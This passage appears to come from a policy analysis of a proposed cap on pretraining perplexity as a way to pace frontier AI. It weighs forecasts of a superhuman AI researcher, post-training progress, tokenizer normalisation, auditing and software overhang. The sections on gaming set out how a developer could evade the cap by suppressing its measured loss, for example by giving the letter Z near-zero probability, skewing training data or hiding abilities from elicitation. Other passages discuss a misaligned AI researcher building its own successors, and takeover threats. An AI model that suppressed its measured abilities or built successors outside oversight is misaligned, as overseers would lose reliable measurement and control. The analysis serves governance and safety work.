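| 75% | 1.5 months | 3.0 months |

After the cap ended, developers could make up some or all of that delay by using the pretraining methods they had found in the meantime.

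### Whether a cap would halve the pace

"At most" is too strong. Even on Ivanov's interval, as little as 35% of progress might continue, in which case a cap would cut the pace by almost two-thirds. The phrase also assumes that post-training would go at least as fast under a cap as it did without one, but it might slow down without better base models. Ivanov's equation adds the effects of loss and date, and has no term for that slowdown.

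Open-weight developers can also train their models on the output of stronger models. Small models could then improve from year to year at the same perplexity partly because the stronger models had improved. Under a cap that covered every leading company, the stronger models would improve more slowly, and some of the 6.9 points would disappear. It is unknown how much of the gain comes from this source, because c includes the effect of everything that changed over time except the base model's loss.

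The estimate of 6.9 points may also be too low. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so it covers the refinement of that approach but not the switch to it. Between GPT-4o and o3, the pair that Lorica compares, ECI rose by 22 points at roughly the same loss. OpenAI released the two models about 11 months apart, so the rise was equivalent to 24 points a year, compared with 16.6 in Epoch AI's overall trend.

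It would be wrong to treat 24 points a year as normal, since people cite this pair because the contrast is so large. But according to Techkoll, Anthropic has reported a similar pattern in its own models, with large gains from reinforcement learning and almost no change in loss. Ivanov's figure may be a fair guide for a cap lasting a few months. Over several years, the chance of another change as large as the move to reasoning models matters more, and data from 2025 and 2026 can't show how likely that is.

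Nineteen models are also a small sample for separating the effects of loss and date, which tend to move together. A high R² shows that the two jointly predict the scores well, but not that the equation has estimated the effect of each correctly. Models from one company share methods and data, so the sample probably contains fewer than 19 independent observations. The 52% also mixes two groups, because it divides a gain of 6.9 points across all 19 models by a gain of 13.3 points among the best ones. If closed models gained the same 6.9 points at fixed perplexity and the leading ones followed Epoch AI's 16.6-point trend, the share would be 42%, but there is no particular reason to expect closed models to gain exactly 6.9 points.

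The recent change in OpenAI's loss makes the closed models even harder to judge. If METR's note is right, pretraining now supplies a larger share of OpenAI's progress than it did in 2025, though the total pace has stayed about the same, and a cap would slow OpenAI by more than Ivanov's estimate implies. If instead much of the apparent acceleration came from a shift towards code in training, pretraining has contributed less than the curve suggests, and a cap would slow OpenAI by less. Loss on ordinary text and scores at a fixed output budget would help decide between these possibilities, and OpenAI has the models to measure both.

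AI can still reach a dangerous level at a slower pace. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that is better at AI research than the best humans. If such a system is a year away at the current pace, it would take about 23 months at 52% of that pace, or between 16 and 34 months using Ivanov's interval. A cap would then add 4 to 22 months for work on monitoring and security.

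## 2 December: the AI Futures Project's verdict on a perplexity cap

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and much of what Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover conclude about a perplexity cap follows from that forecast. The project is a US nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded in October 2024, according to Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project*. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland is the first author of the regular forecast updates on the project's blog, where Larsen has written about *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's proposal for an international slowdown.

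### The forecast behind the urgency

Until the autumn of 2026, the group's evidence suggested somewhat slower progress than in its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

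In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even under Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by that month had been less than 4%.

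All of the update's authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that one would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

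| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, filtered to match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
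| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use only Anthropic's data. The full model gives a later date when it must also match the smaller effect estimated for May. The authors published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

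They want a slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align such a system, and a misaligned AI researcher could build its own successors. China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model weights. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Capping one measure for a few months is modest compared with Lifland's proposal, which is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

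### What the rule would require

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version that drops Pachocki's "other measurements" and replaces the safety milestone with a length of time, "at least the next few months".

The second change makes the rule much easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a new method of monitoring AI works. Stein-Perlman doubted anyone could soon make that kind of judgement with confidence. But the months can run out before monitoring improves. "At least" leaves room for an extension, but supporters of the cap would have to win the argument for one while companies were waiting to start their next training runs.

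A working rule would also have to specify which model's perplexity sets the limit. If each company were limited to the loss of its own best model, companies would not need a common scale, but the rule would preserve the current ranking and OpenAI would keep the advantage of its internal model at 0.732. If the best model from any company set the limit, other developers could keep improving until they matched it, so the cap would at first restrict only the leader. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party to test all the companies on a shared dataset, which would make the second rule possible.

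### Good, but less good than the alternatives

The AI Futures Project thinks the proposal "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They consider it helpful even as stated, if a reasonable third party adjudicates. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithmic progress. Perplexity limits could then be one component of the regime they would consider optimal.

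The AI Futures Project judges a perplexity cap better than no rule because it would slow the development of capabilities at least somewhat. It judges the cap worse than proposals that act on AI research directly, such as limiting research's share of a company's computing power or delaying the use of new models for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares those two proposals.

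A modelling result that Lifland published the day before suggests that the gain over having no rule could be small. On 30 November, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from the announcement. Lifland reports that, in the group's modelling, this pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate.

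If 52% of normal progress continued at fixed perplexity, as Ivanov estimated for open-weight models, a company that froze its loss for six weeks would be about 20 days behind when the freeze ended. The gap between 20 days and two or three days probably exists because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the pause, so the postponed run can use better methods. Lifland's result doesn't transfer directly to a cap, because Anthropic postponed one run, whereas a cap would bind every leading developer for longer. Still, a six-month cap could easily delay progress by far less than six months.

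### Answering "when" with "now"

Two of the difficulties Pachocki raises, the detachment from evaluations and the unknown floor, make it hard to choose a limit in advance. Anyone who wants to stop development only when it becomes dangerous needs to know how dangerous a given loss is and how much further the loss can fall.

Larsen and colleagues regard both difficulties as questions about when to slow down, and they think it is "pretty clearly a good idea" to do so now. Their reasons include inadequate alignment and control, inadequate security, and a society unprepared for recursive self-improvement. If now is the right time, the limit can be set at today's loss without working out what that number means.

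The answer works for people who accept the premise, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The answer is much less satisfying to someone like Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely confirmed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them.

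Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is about automating AI research and is no evidence about the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may depend on data from fields outside AI, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains a good deal of Anthropic's acceleration. In one published model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

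The dispute over how much AI helps researchers is just as important. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models, which is hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times in research labour and only 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress.

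These figures probably underestimate AI's total effect, because the OpenAI survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 and so left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true speed-up to be a little higher than the survey implies. But the doubts are serious enough that a reasonable person could expect dangerous AI to arrive years later than Larsen and colleagues do.

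For that person, slowing down now would use up some of the US lead over China, as well as delaying the benefits of AI. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and any lead used up in 2027 would not be available in 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. Someone who still preferred to slow down later would need a trigger, and would face Pachocki's two difficulties again. Starting now would not solve them for this person, because it means relying on a forecast the person rejects instead of answering a question about perplexity.

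The other reasons for slowing down are less disputed, since poor security and unprepared institutions are problems whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks AI is already moving too fast for institutions. But Leicht takes pacing to mean going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they are not, and considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. Someone with this view might accept a cap today and would certainly ask what would raise it.

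Larsen and colleagues would eventually face that question too. Being right about "now" is enough to set the first limit, but after a few months the adjudicator would have to extend the cap, end it or set a lower level. To choose a lower level, it would need to know what a loss of 0.70 makes possible and how close the floor is.

### A superhuman AI researcher without better pretraining

Larsen and colleagues take the post-training gap much more seriously. They say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better base models, but find it plausible that today's base models would be enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". That system could then most likely build even smarter AIs despite the cap. They conclude that a durable slowdown will ultimately have to cover more than perplexity.

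The jump from GPT-4o to o3, which Lorica cites, supports the opening step. If today's base models have as much unused ability as GPT-4o's did, a cap at today's loss would still allow a lot of progress. The forecasting model also supports this step. When Lifland and colleagues adjust it to match METR's estimate, in the median case the AI of September 2026 already has the research taste of a median researcher. Post-training would then have to improve that taste to the level of the best researcher.

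That distance may be hard to cover with reinforcement learning, which works most easily when developers can score attempts quickly. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then colleagues may disagree about why it worked. Pachocki would expect surprising abilities to come mainly from better compression, and if research taste is one of them, a perplexity cap would hold back the ability that Larsen and colleagues fear. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 can't settle this, because the gains there were largest on problems that are easy to score.

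If a company does build a superhuman AI researcher under the cap, however, the system could work on improvements that don't require a lower loss. It could look for better ways to do reinforcement learning, design new training tasks, or improve the software that lets models use tools. It could also find a cheaper way to train or run a model of the same perplexity, which would let the company afford more copies of its researcher.

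How far such a system could get depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. A perplexity cap weakens the last step because it closes off one way of turning research into better models.

The same cap could stop an intelligence explosion or merely delay it, depending on the strength of the loop. In an invented example, each gain in ability leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large, so progress accelerates. A cap that let through only 52% of each gain, to borrow Ivanov's figure, would reduce the multiplier to 0.78, and each gain would be smaller than the one before. If the multiplier started at 2.5, the cap would reduce it to 1.3 and progress would still accelerate.

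Davidson is less bullish about acceleration than the AI Futures Project and thinks the evidence could still go either way. One reason is that experiments need computing power, which extra AI researchers do not supply. Another is that some better algorithms may emerge only when developers train at a larger scale, and Davidson notes that progress might be much slower if they could not scale up. A perplexity cap would rule out many of the pretraining runs in which such discoveries might occur, although companies could still enlarge their reinforcement learning runs. However, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and Davidson expects progress to become much faster once AI automates AI research, even if it does not keep accelerating.

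Larsen and colleagues are therefore right to treat the route as a serious possibility, and their wording is suitably cautious. They say it could plausibly lead to a superhuman AI researcher, and use "most likely" only for what that researcher could do afterwards.

### Whether a weak rule would displace a better one

Larsen and colleagues argue that even if post-training is enough to create the danger, a rule that doesn't restrict it is incomplete, not harmful. Such a rule is still worth having unless it persuades people that the danger has been dealt with. Larsen and colleagues recognise this exception, which they call crowding out: companies or governments might adopt a perplexity cap in place of something stronger.

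The AI Futures Project thinks a first standard would most likely help stronger measures more than it would displace them. Once companies had accepted an outside limit on training and a third party was checking it, the same arrangement could be extended to limit progress outside pretraining. The first standard would already have shown that competitors can agree on a limit. Similarly, Lifland values Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, partly as practice.

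The trade-off is easy to write down. Let d be the delay the cap achieves by itself, D the delay a stronger regime would achieve, and Δp the change the cap makes to the chance of getting that regime. Then, roughly,

net delay = d + Δp × D

If the stronger regime would delay AI progress by a year, a cap that delays it by only 10 days does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of that regime by more than about 3 percentage points. For a cap that delays progress by 2.9 months, the figure implied by Ivanov's estimate for a six-month cap with no catching up afterwards, the break-even point is about 24 percentage points. The value of a weaker cap depends more on its political effects, and such a cap could be well worth having if it made the stronger regime even slightly more likely.

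There is thin evidence for each side. Under Davidmanheim's post, Manheim observed that accounts friendly to OpenAI had very quickly rallied around the perplexity idea and were defending it at length. Manheim would have begun by stopping all training until developers agreed on rules, and a popular partial limit could make that harder to obtain. However, the idea did not prevent others from proposing alternatives. Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors.

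Proposals on company blogs don't compete for space the way bills in a legislature do, though, and one measure is more likely to crowd out others once lawmakers have passed it and moved on. It also matters how people would interpret the results, since models would probably keep getting better under a cap. Supporters of pacing could take this as a reason to limit post-training as well, while opponents could take it as proof that pacing doesn't work. The supporters would have the stronger argument if the companies had said from the start that the cap covered only pretraining and that other limits would follow.

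## Whether perplexity can be compared across companies and protected from gaming

For a common limit to work, a given perplexity has to mean the same thing at every company, and companies must not be able to game the limit by changing their measured perplexity without changing what their models can do. Larsen and colleagues expect little trouble with comparison and worry more about gaming.

### Tokens of different lengths

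Log-perplexity is a model's average loss per token, and companies cut text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a loss of 0.25 nats per character. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average three, their losses per token are 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A cap that forbids losses below 0.8 would allow the first model and ban the second.

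Real tokenizers differ by more than this. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 post by a company that sells AI coding tools, counts the tokens in one 2,888-character code file. The last column below is calculated for a model exactly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming Astra uses the GPT-5.x tokenizer and would have its published loss of 0.761 on this file.

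| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Characters per token | Loss per token of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| Claude (previous) | 898 | 3.22 | 0.58 |
| Claude (newest) | 1,178 | 2.45 | 0.44 |

Every row describes a model of the same quality, 0.18 nats per character. But a limit of 0.70 nats per token would leave OpenAI and xAI room to improve and put Google and Anthropic in breach. The per-token gap between the top and bottom rows is about twice the improvement OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

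David Manheim, who posts on LessWrong as Davidmanheim, objected on the day of Pachocki's proposal that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff members replied that adjusting for the difference is not hard.

They are right about the arithmetic. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) explains that each token stands for a particular sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, and that developers choose the list of tokens before training begins. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, for instance, token 290 is " the" and token 6602 is " token". A file has the same number of bytes however a tokenizer divides it, so an evaluator can calculate

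loss per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / number of bytes

Both models in the example score 0.25, since ordinary English letters take one byte each. The evaluator has to count the tokens in the test text itself, because the ratio between two companies' token counts varies with the text. Playcode found that Claude's newest tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's on the code file but only about 1.4 times as many on English prose.

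The adjustment leaves one small error, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Queue" could be split into "Q", "ue" and "ue", or into "Qu", "e" and "ue". The usual test counts only the probability the model gives to the split the tokenizer actually makes, and leaves out the probability of the others. This overstates the loss, but normally by too little to matter.

Manheim also had a complaint about fairness that the arithmetic doesn't resolve. Manheim argues that people trying in good faith to reach a common rule do not leave it to others to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The complaint is reasonable, though Manheim accepts that Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for the adjustment. OpenAI could settle the matter by restating its own figures per byte.

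Companies change their tokenizers, so the adjustment is needed even for the trend within one company's models, which Mowshowitz thinks matters most at first. Claude's newest tokenizer produces 31% more tokens from the code file than its predecessor. Switching from the old tokenizer to the new one would reduce a loss of 0.76 to 0.58 without improving the model, a drop as large as the one from GPT-4 to OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

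### A shared test set

Dividing by bytes gives companies a common unit, but they still test on different texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the Anthropic and OpenAI curves can be compared, not their heights. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that outsiders were producing leaderboards within hours of Anthropic's release. One put Anthropic about two months ahead of OpenAI, and another ranked every lab in bits per byte of parliamentary speech. The second ranking used a sensible unit, but skill at predicting parliamentary speech may be a poor guide to skill at AI research.

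Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Ivanov's study, which tested 19 open-weight models on the same recent text, is good evidence for this. But Ivanov could download those models. To test a closed model, an evaluator would need the company's help. The company could run the text through its base model and report the probability of every token, or it could let the evaluator run the test on the company's machines.

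Copyright also makes it harder to share test text. Ivanov published the code for the study but not the text, and anyone who collects the text again with the same scripts may get slightly different files. An official test set would need licensed material or text that people had written for the purpose.

The evaluator would also have to keep the test text secret, because a company that had seen it could train its model to predict that text badly and so appear further from the limit. Manheim concedes that sabotaging perplexity on a given dataset would be trivial. On an ordinary benchmark, the concern is that a company that has seen the questions can score too well. Under a perplexity cap, no company would want its model to memorise the test text, because that would lower the model's loss and bring it closer to the limit.

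So the evaluator would need fresh text for each round of tests, which may be easier or harder to predict than the old text. For example, if programmers rely more on AI next year, their code may become more uniform, and every model's loss on it would fall. The evaluator could correct for much of this by running the same older model on each new set of text and setting the limit relative to that model's loss.

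Differences in training data are harder to deal with. Ord worries, about OpenAI's curve, that more code in training lowers loss on code without making a model more capable, and this worry also applies to comparisons between companies. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from decisions about how much code to include. The day after Pachocki's post, O'Shei (2026) objected in a short critique, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the size of its vocabulary and the kind of text in the data. Dividing by bytes answers the objection about tokenizers and vocabularies but not the one about data.

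A broad mixture of texts would help, because Ivanov found that large collections agreed with one another better than individual datasets did. But a cap requires precise measurement, so the mixture would have to help a great deal. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's figures after February 2026, loss falls by about 0.013 a month, less than 2% of its present level. If a company's choice of training data moved its result by 3%, the company would appear almost two months further ahead or behind than it was.

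The problem is smaller if the rule limits each company to the loss of its own best existing model. Any advantage a company has on the test text then affects both its old and new models, so it mostly cancels out. The company could still distort the comparison by changing its training data between the two models.

### A capable model with infinite perplexity

Larsen and colleagues illustrate gaming with a model that never outputs the letter Z. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model of this kind, since it would lose very little by writing "dimensions" instead of "size" or "nil" instead of "zero". But it would give zero probability to every token that contains a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test text that included such a token. A perplexity cap would allow this model however capable it was, because the cap restricts only models with low perplexity. Ivanov had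 used the same example two days earlier, adding that companies might get away with "less stupid things in this spirit".

Nobody would be fooled by an infinite result, but a milder version of the example shows why the problem is still serious. Suppose the model gives tokens with a Z a probability of one in a million instead of zero, so that each has a loss of 13.8 nats. If one token in 200 contains a Z, these tokens add about 0.07 to the average, and a model with a loss of 0.69 on everything else scores 0.76. It would appear about level with GPT-6.2 Astra but would really be in the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities.

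An evaluator who examined the loss token by token would still catch the letter-Z attack, because the same letter would appear in all the worst predictions. Larsen and colleagues call this attack quite obvious and are more concerned that subtler ones probably exist.

Such attacks are possible because perplexity depends on how confident a model is, as well as on whether its best guess is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. If two models rank the correct token first at every step of a text, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 60%, their losses are 0.11 and 0.51. Yet they produce the same words if both always output their top choice.

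Developers spend billions of dollars to lower a model's loss, but meeting a cap only requires keeping loss high, which almost anyone can do. Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable" for this reason, referring to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Manheim replied that the perplexity of a base model is harder to manipulate than most other plausible metrics.

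Manheim seems right that perplexity is harder to game than benchmark scores. A company under a cap on benchmark scores would only need to train its model to get a few hundred or a few thousand questions wrong. A perplexity test can include millions of tokens of unseen text on every subject. To look worse on all of it, the company would have to interfere with the model's predictions broadly, which is more likely to leave a pattern or damage the model.

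Larsen and colleagues conclude that perplexity is less gameable than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete metric. A company that promises a safety case writes the argument and selects the evidence itself. Since people disagree about what makes such an argument viable, the company can keep its promise with a weak argument without falsifying anything. To get around a perplexity cap, it has to alter the model, the training data or the test, and an auditor can look for those changes.

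### When it is unclear what counts as gaming

A rule could forbid companies from raising perplexity on purpose, but some changes that raise it may also have ordinary engineering reasons. Larsen and colleagues think it could be "genuinely quite unclear" which of these changes count as gaming.

One example from the AI Futures Project is a change in the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next. An evaluator could still measure its loss on the next token, but that wouldn't capture what the model had learned about later ones. A company might make this change to generate text faster, to get a more capable model at the same measured loss, or both.

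Masked prediction would cause more trouble. The developer hides tokens inside a text, and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. A model that sees only "The capital of" must spread its probability over a couple of hundred countries, but one that sees "The capital of ___ is Paris" can be almost certain that the missing word is "France". A loss of 0.5 therefore means something quite different in masked prediction than in next-token prediction. A model trained only on masked text might do terribly at next-token prediction, and so comply with the cap, despite having learned a great deal.

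Their second case is a company that changes its tokenizer "in some weird ways". Dividing by bytes corrects for token length, but not for the error that arises when the model spreads its probability over several ways of cutting the same text. An odd enough tokenizer might make that error large. An auditor couldn't assume that inefficiency would deter a company from using an odd tokenizer. Pickled ML regards inefficient tokenizers as basically fine, since a slightly larger vocabulary makes up for this.

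Training data can produce the same ambiguity. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains on datasets that worsen perplexity in a way that is hard to undo. A developer of medical AI could have good reasons to train on a lot of clinical text and little code, and its model would then predict code badly. A company trying to evade a cap could make a similar choice and give the same explanation.

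An adjudicator could try to judge these cases by the company's purpose, using internal documents and interviews, or by the effect on the model, which means checking whether it is much more capable than its loss would suggest. Ivanov's equation, which predicts a capability score from loss and release date, fits open-weight models closely enough for a large exception to stand out. But a model with unusually good post-training would stand out too. The adjudicator could reduce that confusion by giving several companies' base models the same brief training before comparing their scores.

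This would not tell the adjudicator how to treat an honest company whose new method produces more ability at the same perplexity. If the cap is meant to slow capabilities, the method defeats it whatever the company intended. But a company that followed the written rule could fairly object to a penalty. The adjudicator would do better to change the measurement for everyone, for example by adding a second test, than to accuse the company of cheating.

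### What auditors would need

Larsen and colleagues write that a cap needs competent technical auditors unless everyone is willing to rely on the companies' good faith. The auditors would read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to check for anything like the letter-Z trick. They might also carry out elicitation, which is extra training meant to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

A small expert team could read the training code, but pretraining sets run to trillions of tokens, so auditors would have to sample the data, search for suspicious patterns and ask where each part came from. They could also train a small model with the company's code and data and compare it with one trained by a standard method. If the company's recipe gave a much higher loss at the same level of ability, they would have reason to examine that recipe more closely.

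For elicitation, an auditor might briefly continue training the base model on ordinary text and then measure its loss again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69, while the same training lowers the loss of a model with a known history only from 0.76 to 0.75. The larger drop would suggest that the first model could already predict the text well and that something had been suppressing its score. The brief format training that Xuyang, Luo and colleagues gave to coding models is some precedent for drawing out ability with so little training.

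Deciding how much extra training to give is difficult, because too little leaves a well-hidden ability hidden, while too much teaches the model something new and makes a company that has followed the rules appear to have broken them. Using the same fixed amount on every company's model would make the test fairer, but a company that knew the amount could try to hide an ability just deeply enough to survive it. Larsen and colleagues raise this kind of worry about data whose effects are "hard to undo with elicitation."

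Companies would also have to trust the auditors with their most valuable secrets. Pachocki hesitated to publish even OpenAI's loss figures, and competitors could learn far more from training code and data. The auditors would need security at least as good as the companies' own. Many of the people skilled enough to spot a subtle trick in a pretraining run have also worked for one of the companies or would like to. An audit body could pay well and bar its staff from joining a developer for some time after they leave, but both measures would slow hiring, which is a problem for a cap that is supposed to start now.

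Larsen and colleagues' support depends on a reasonable third party, which would have to rule on disputed cases as well as run the tests. It would need the power to demand access and delay training runs, because otherwise a company could ignore rulings it disagreed with. If it could only publish measurements, it might still embarrass a company, but rivals deciding whether to hold back would probably want more than that.

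### Whether the standard could improve in time

Larsen and colleagues do not expect the first version of the rule to be secure. They hope it would set a baseline that people could amend over time, and they think "egregious gaming would most likely be noticed".

Blatant gaming seems likely to be caught even without excellent auditors. Many people work on a large pretraining run, and a plan to worsen a model's predictions would be hard to hide from all of them. Some who found out might well report it, given how many AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing. Outsiders would also find it strange if a company's products were far better than expected from its model's perplexity.

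Smaller distortions are less likely to attract attention, but they can still hide a lot of progress. At OpenAI's recent pace, raising measured loss by 0.03 would hide more than two months of progress, over a third of the improvement that a six-month cap is meant to prevent. A company could cause a shift of this size through its choice of training data and defend that choice on ordinary grounds.

Amending the rule as loopholes emerge also suits a long-lasting regime better than the one Larsen and colleagues assess, which might run for only a few months. If auditors found a loophole only after a training run of three or four months had ended, they could close it for the next round, but the company would already have the model. They could order the company not to use it, but they would then have to make sure nobody did.

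Approval in advance would avoid some of this. Before a run, a company would tell the adjudicator which tokenizer, training objective and broad mixture of data it planned to use, and explain any change from its previous model. The adjudicator could then settle unclear cases before the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the run, when a refusal would be much easier to accept. Auditors could also measure loss during training. Loss falls gradually, so an unexplained rise or plateau would show up early. But outsiders would then be supervising how companies train their models instead of just checking one number at the end, which gives up much of the simplicity that made perplexity attractive.

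## Unused algorithmic progress, and the pacing proposals the authors prefer

A perplexity cap limits the models that companies train, but not what their researchers learn about training. Larsen and colleagues consider this a worrying weakness that Pachocki did not mention. Even if nobody gamed the cap, companies would accumulate better methods while it was in force and could use them quickly once it ended.

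### How the overhang builds up

Much pretraining research happens outside the largest training runs. Researchers can test an idea for filtering data or arranging a model's layers on small models, whose loss is far above any limit under discussion. If the idea helps at several sizes, they can estimate its effect on a full-size model. Normally the company would then use the idea in its next base model. Under a cap, the company would save the idea for later and start testing the next one, because whichever company had the best methods when the cap ended could soon have the best model.

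In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this stock of unused methods a "software overhang". A company could combine months of improvements in one training run if regulators relaxed the cap or the company broke it. The run would still take time, but the company would not have to repeat the research. Larsen and colleagues think its models could return close to the original trend.

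Other developers could also obtain the methods while the cap was in force. A training method is harder to guard than a base model, which is an enormous file, because the method may fit in a few pages or in an employee's memory. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that thieves could use a company's algorithmic innovations to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model, and points to recent security failures at AI companies.

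If the methods that American companies were holding back were stolen, a Chinese company outside the agreement could train with them. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, expected that such a theft would probably end the pacing suddenly. American companies would then start using the methods too, so one theft could release the overhang of unused progress on both sides.

Larsen and colleagues say Pachocki's proposal would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep using what they learned about post-training.

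### An example with invented numbers

Suppose capability starts at zero and normally grows by one point a month. A six-month cap halves that growth, and companies save the other half as unused methods. When the cap ends, capability is at 3 instead of 6, and companies have 3 points of unused progress. If they apply it evenly over the next two months, on top of normal growth, capability grows by 2.5 points a month.

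| Month | No cap | Cap, then release of banked progress | Cap, with nothing banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

With the banked progress, capability is back on trend at month 8 and reaches level 12 in month 12, the same month it would have without a cap. If companies had banked nothing, it would reach level 12 three months later, in month 15.

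The cap delays lower levels in both cases. Even with the release, level 4 arrives 2.4 months late and level 6 arrives 1.2 months late. So the value of the cap depends on which level is dangerous. A company that needed to secure its data centres before level 4 would gain 2.4 months, but diplomats who needed a treaty before level 12 would gain no time.

The release also takes capability from level 3 to level 8 in two months instead of five. In effect, the cap has moved three months from that stretch to the one below level 3. Safety researchers would probably prefer to have those months above level 3, since they learn more about dangerous models by studying similar ones.

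Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a cap harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra "serial time" does good. Serial time is calendar time, which matters most for work that people cannot speed up by adding staff, such as experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

The test is fair, but a cap does not pass it just by slowing progress for a while. In the example, the cap adds no time before level 12, so anyone worried mainly about level 12 would get a faster climb with no benefit in return.

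Full recovery is the extreme case, however. The lasting delay is

lasting delay = (points lost under the cap − points recovered later) / normal monthly growth

If companies could recover only 1.5 of the 3 points, level 12 would come 1.5 months late.

### How much companies could recover

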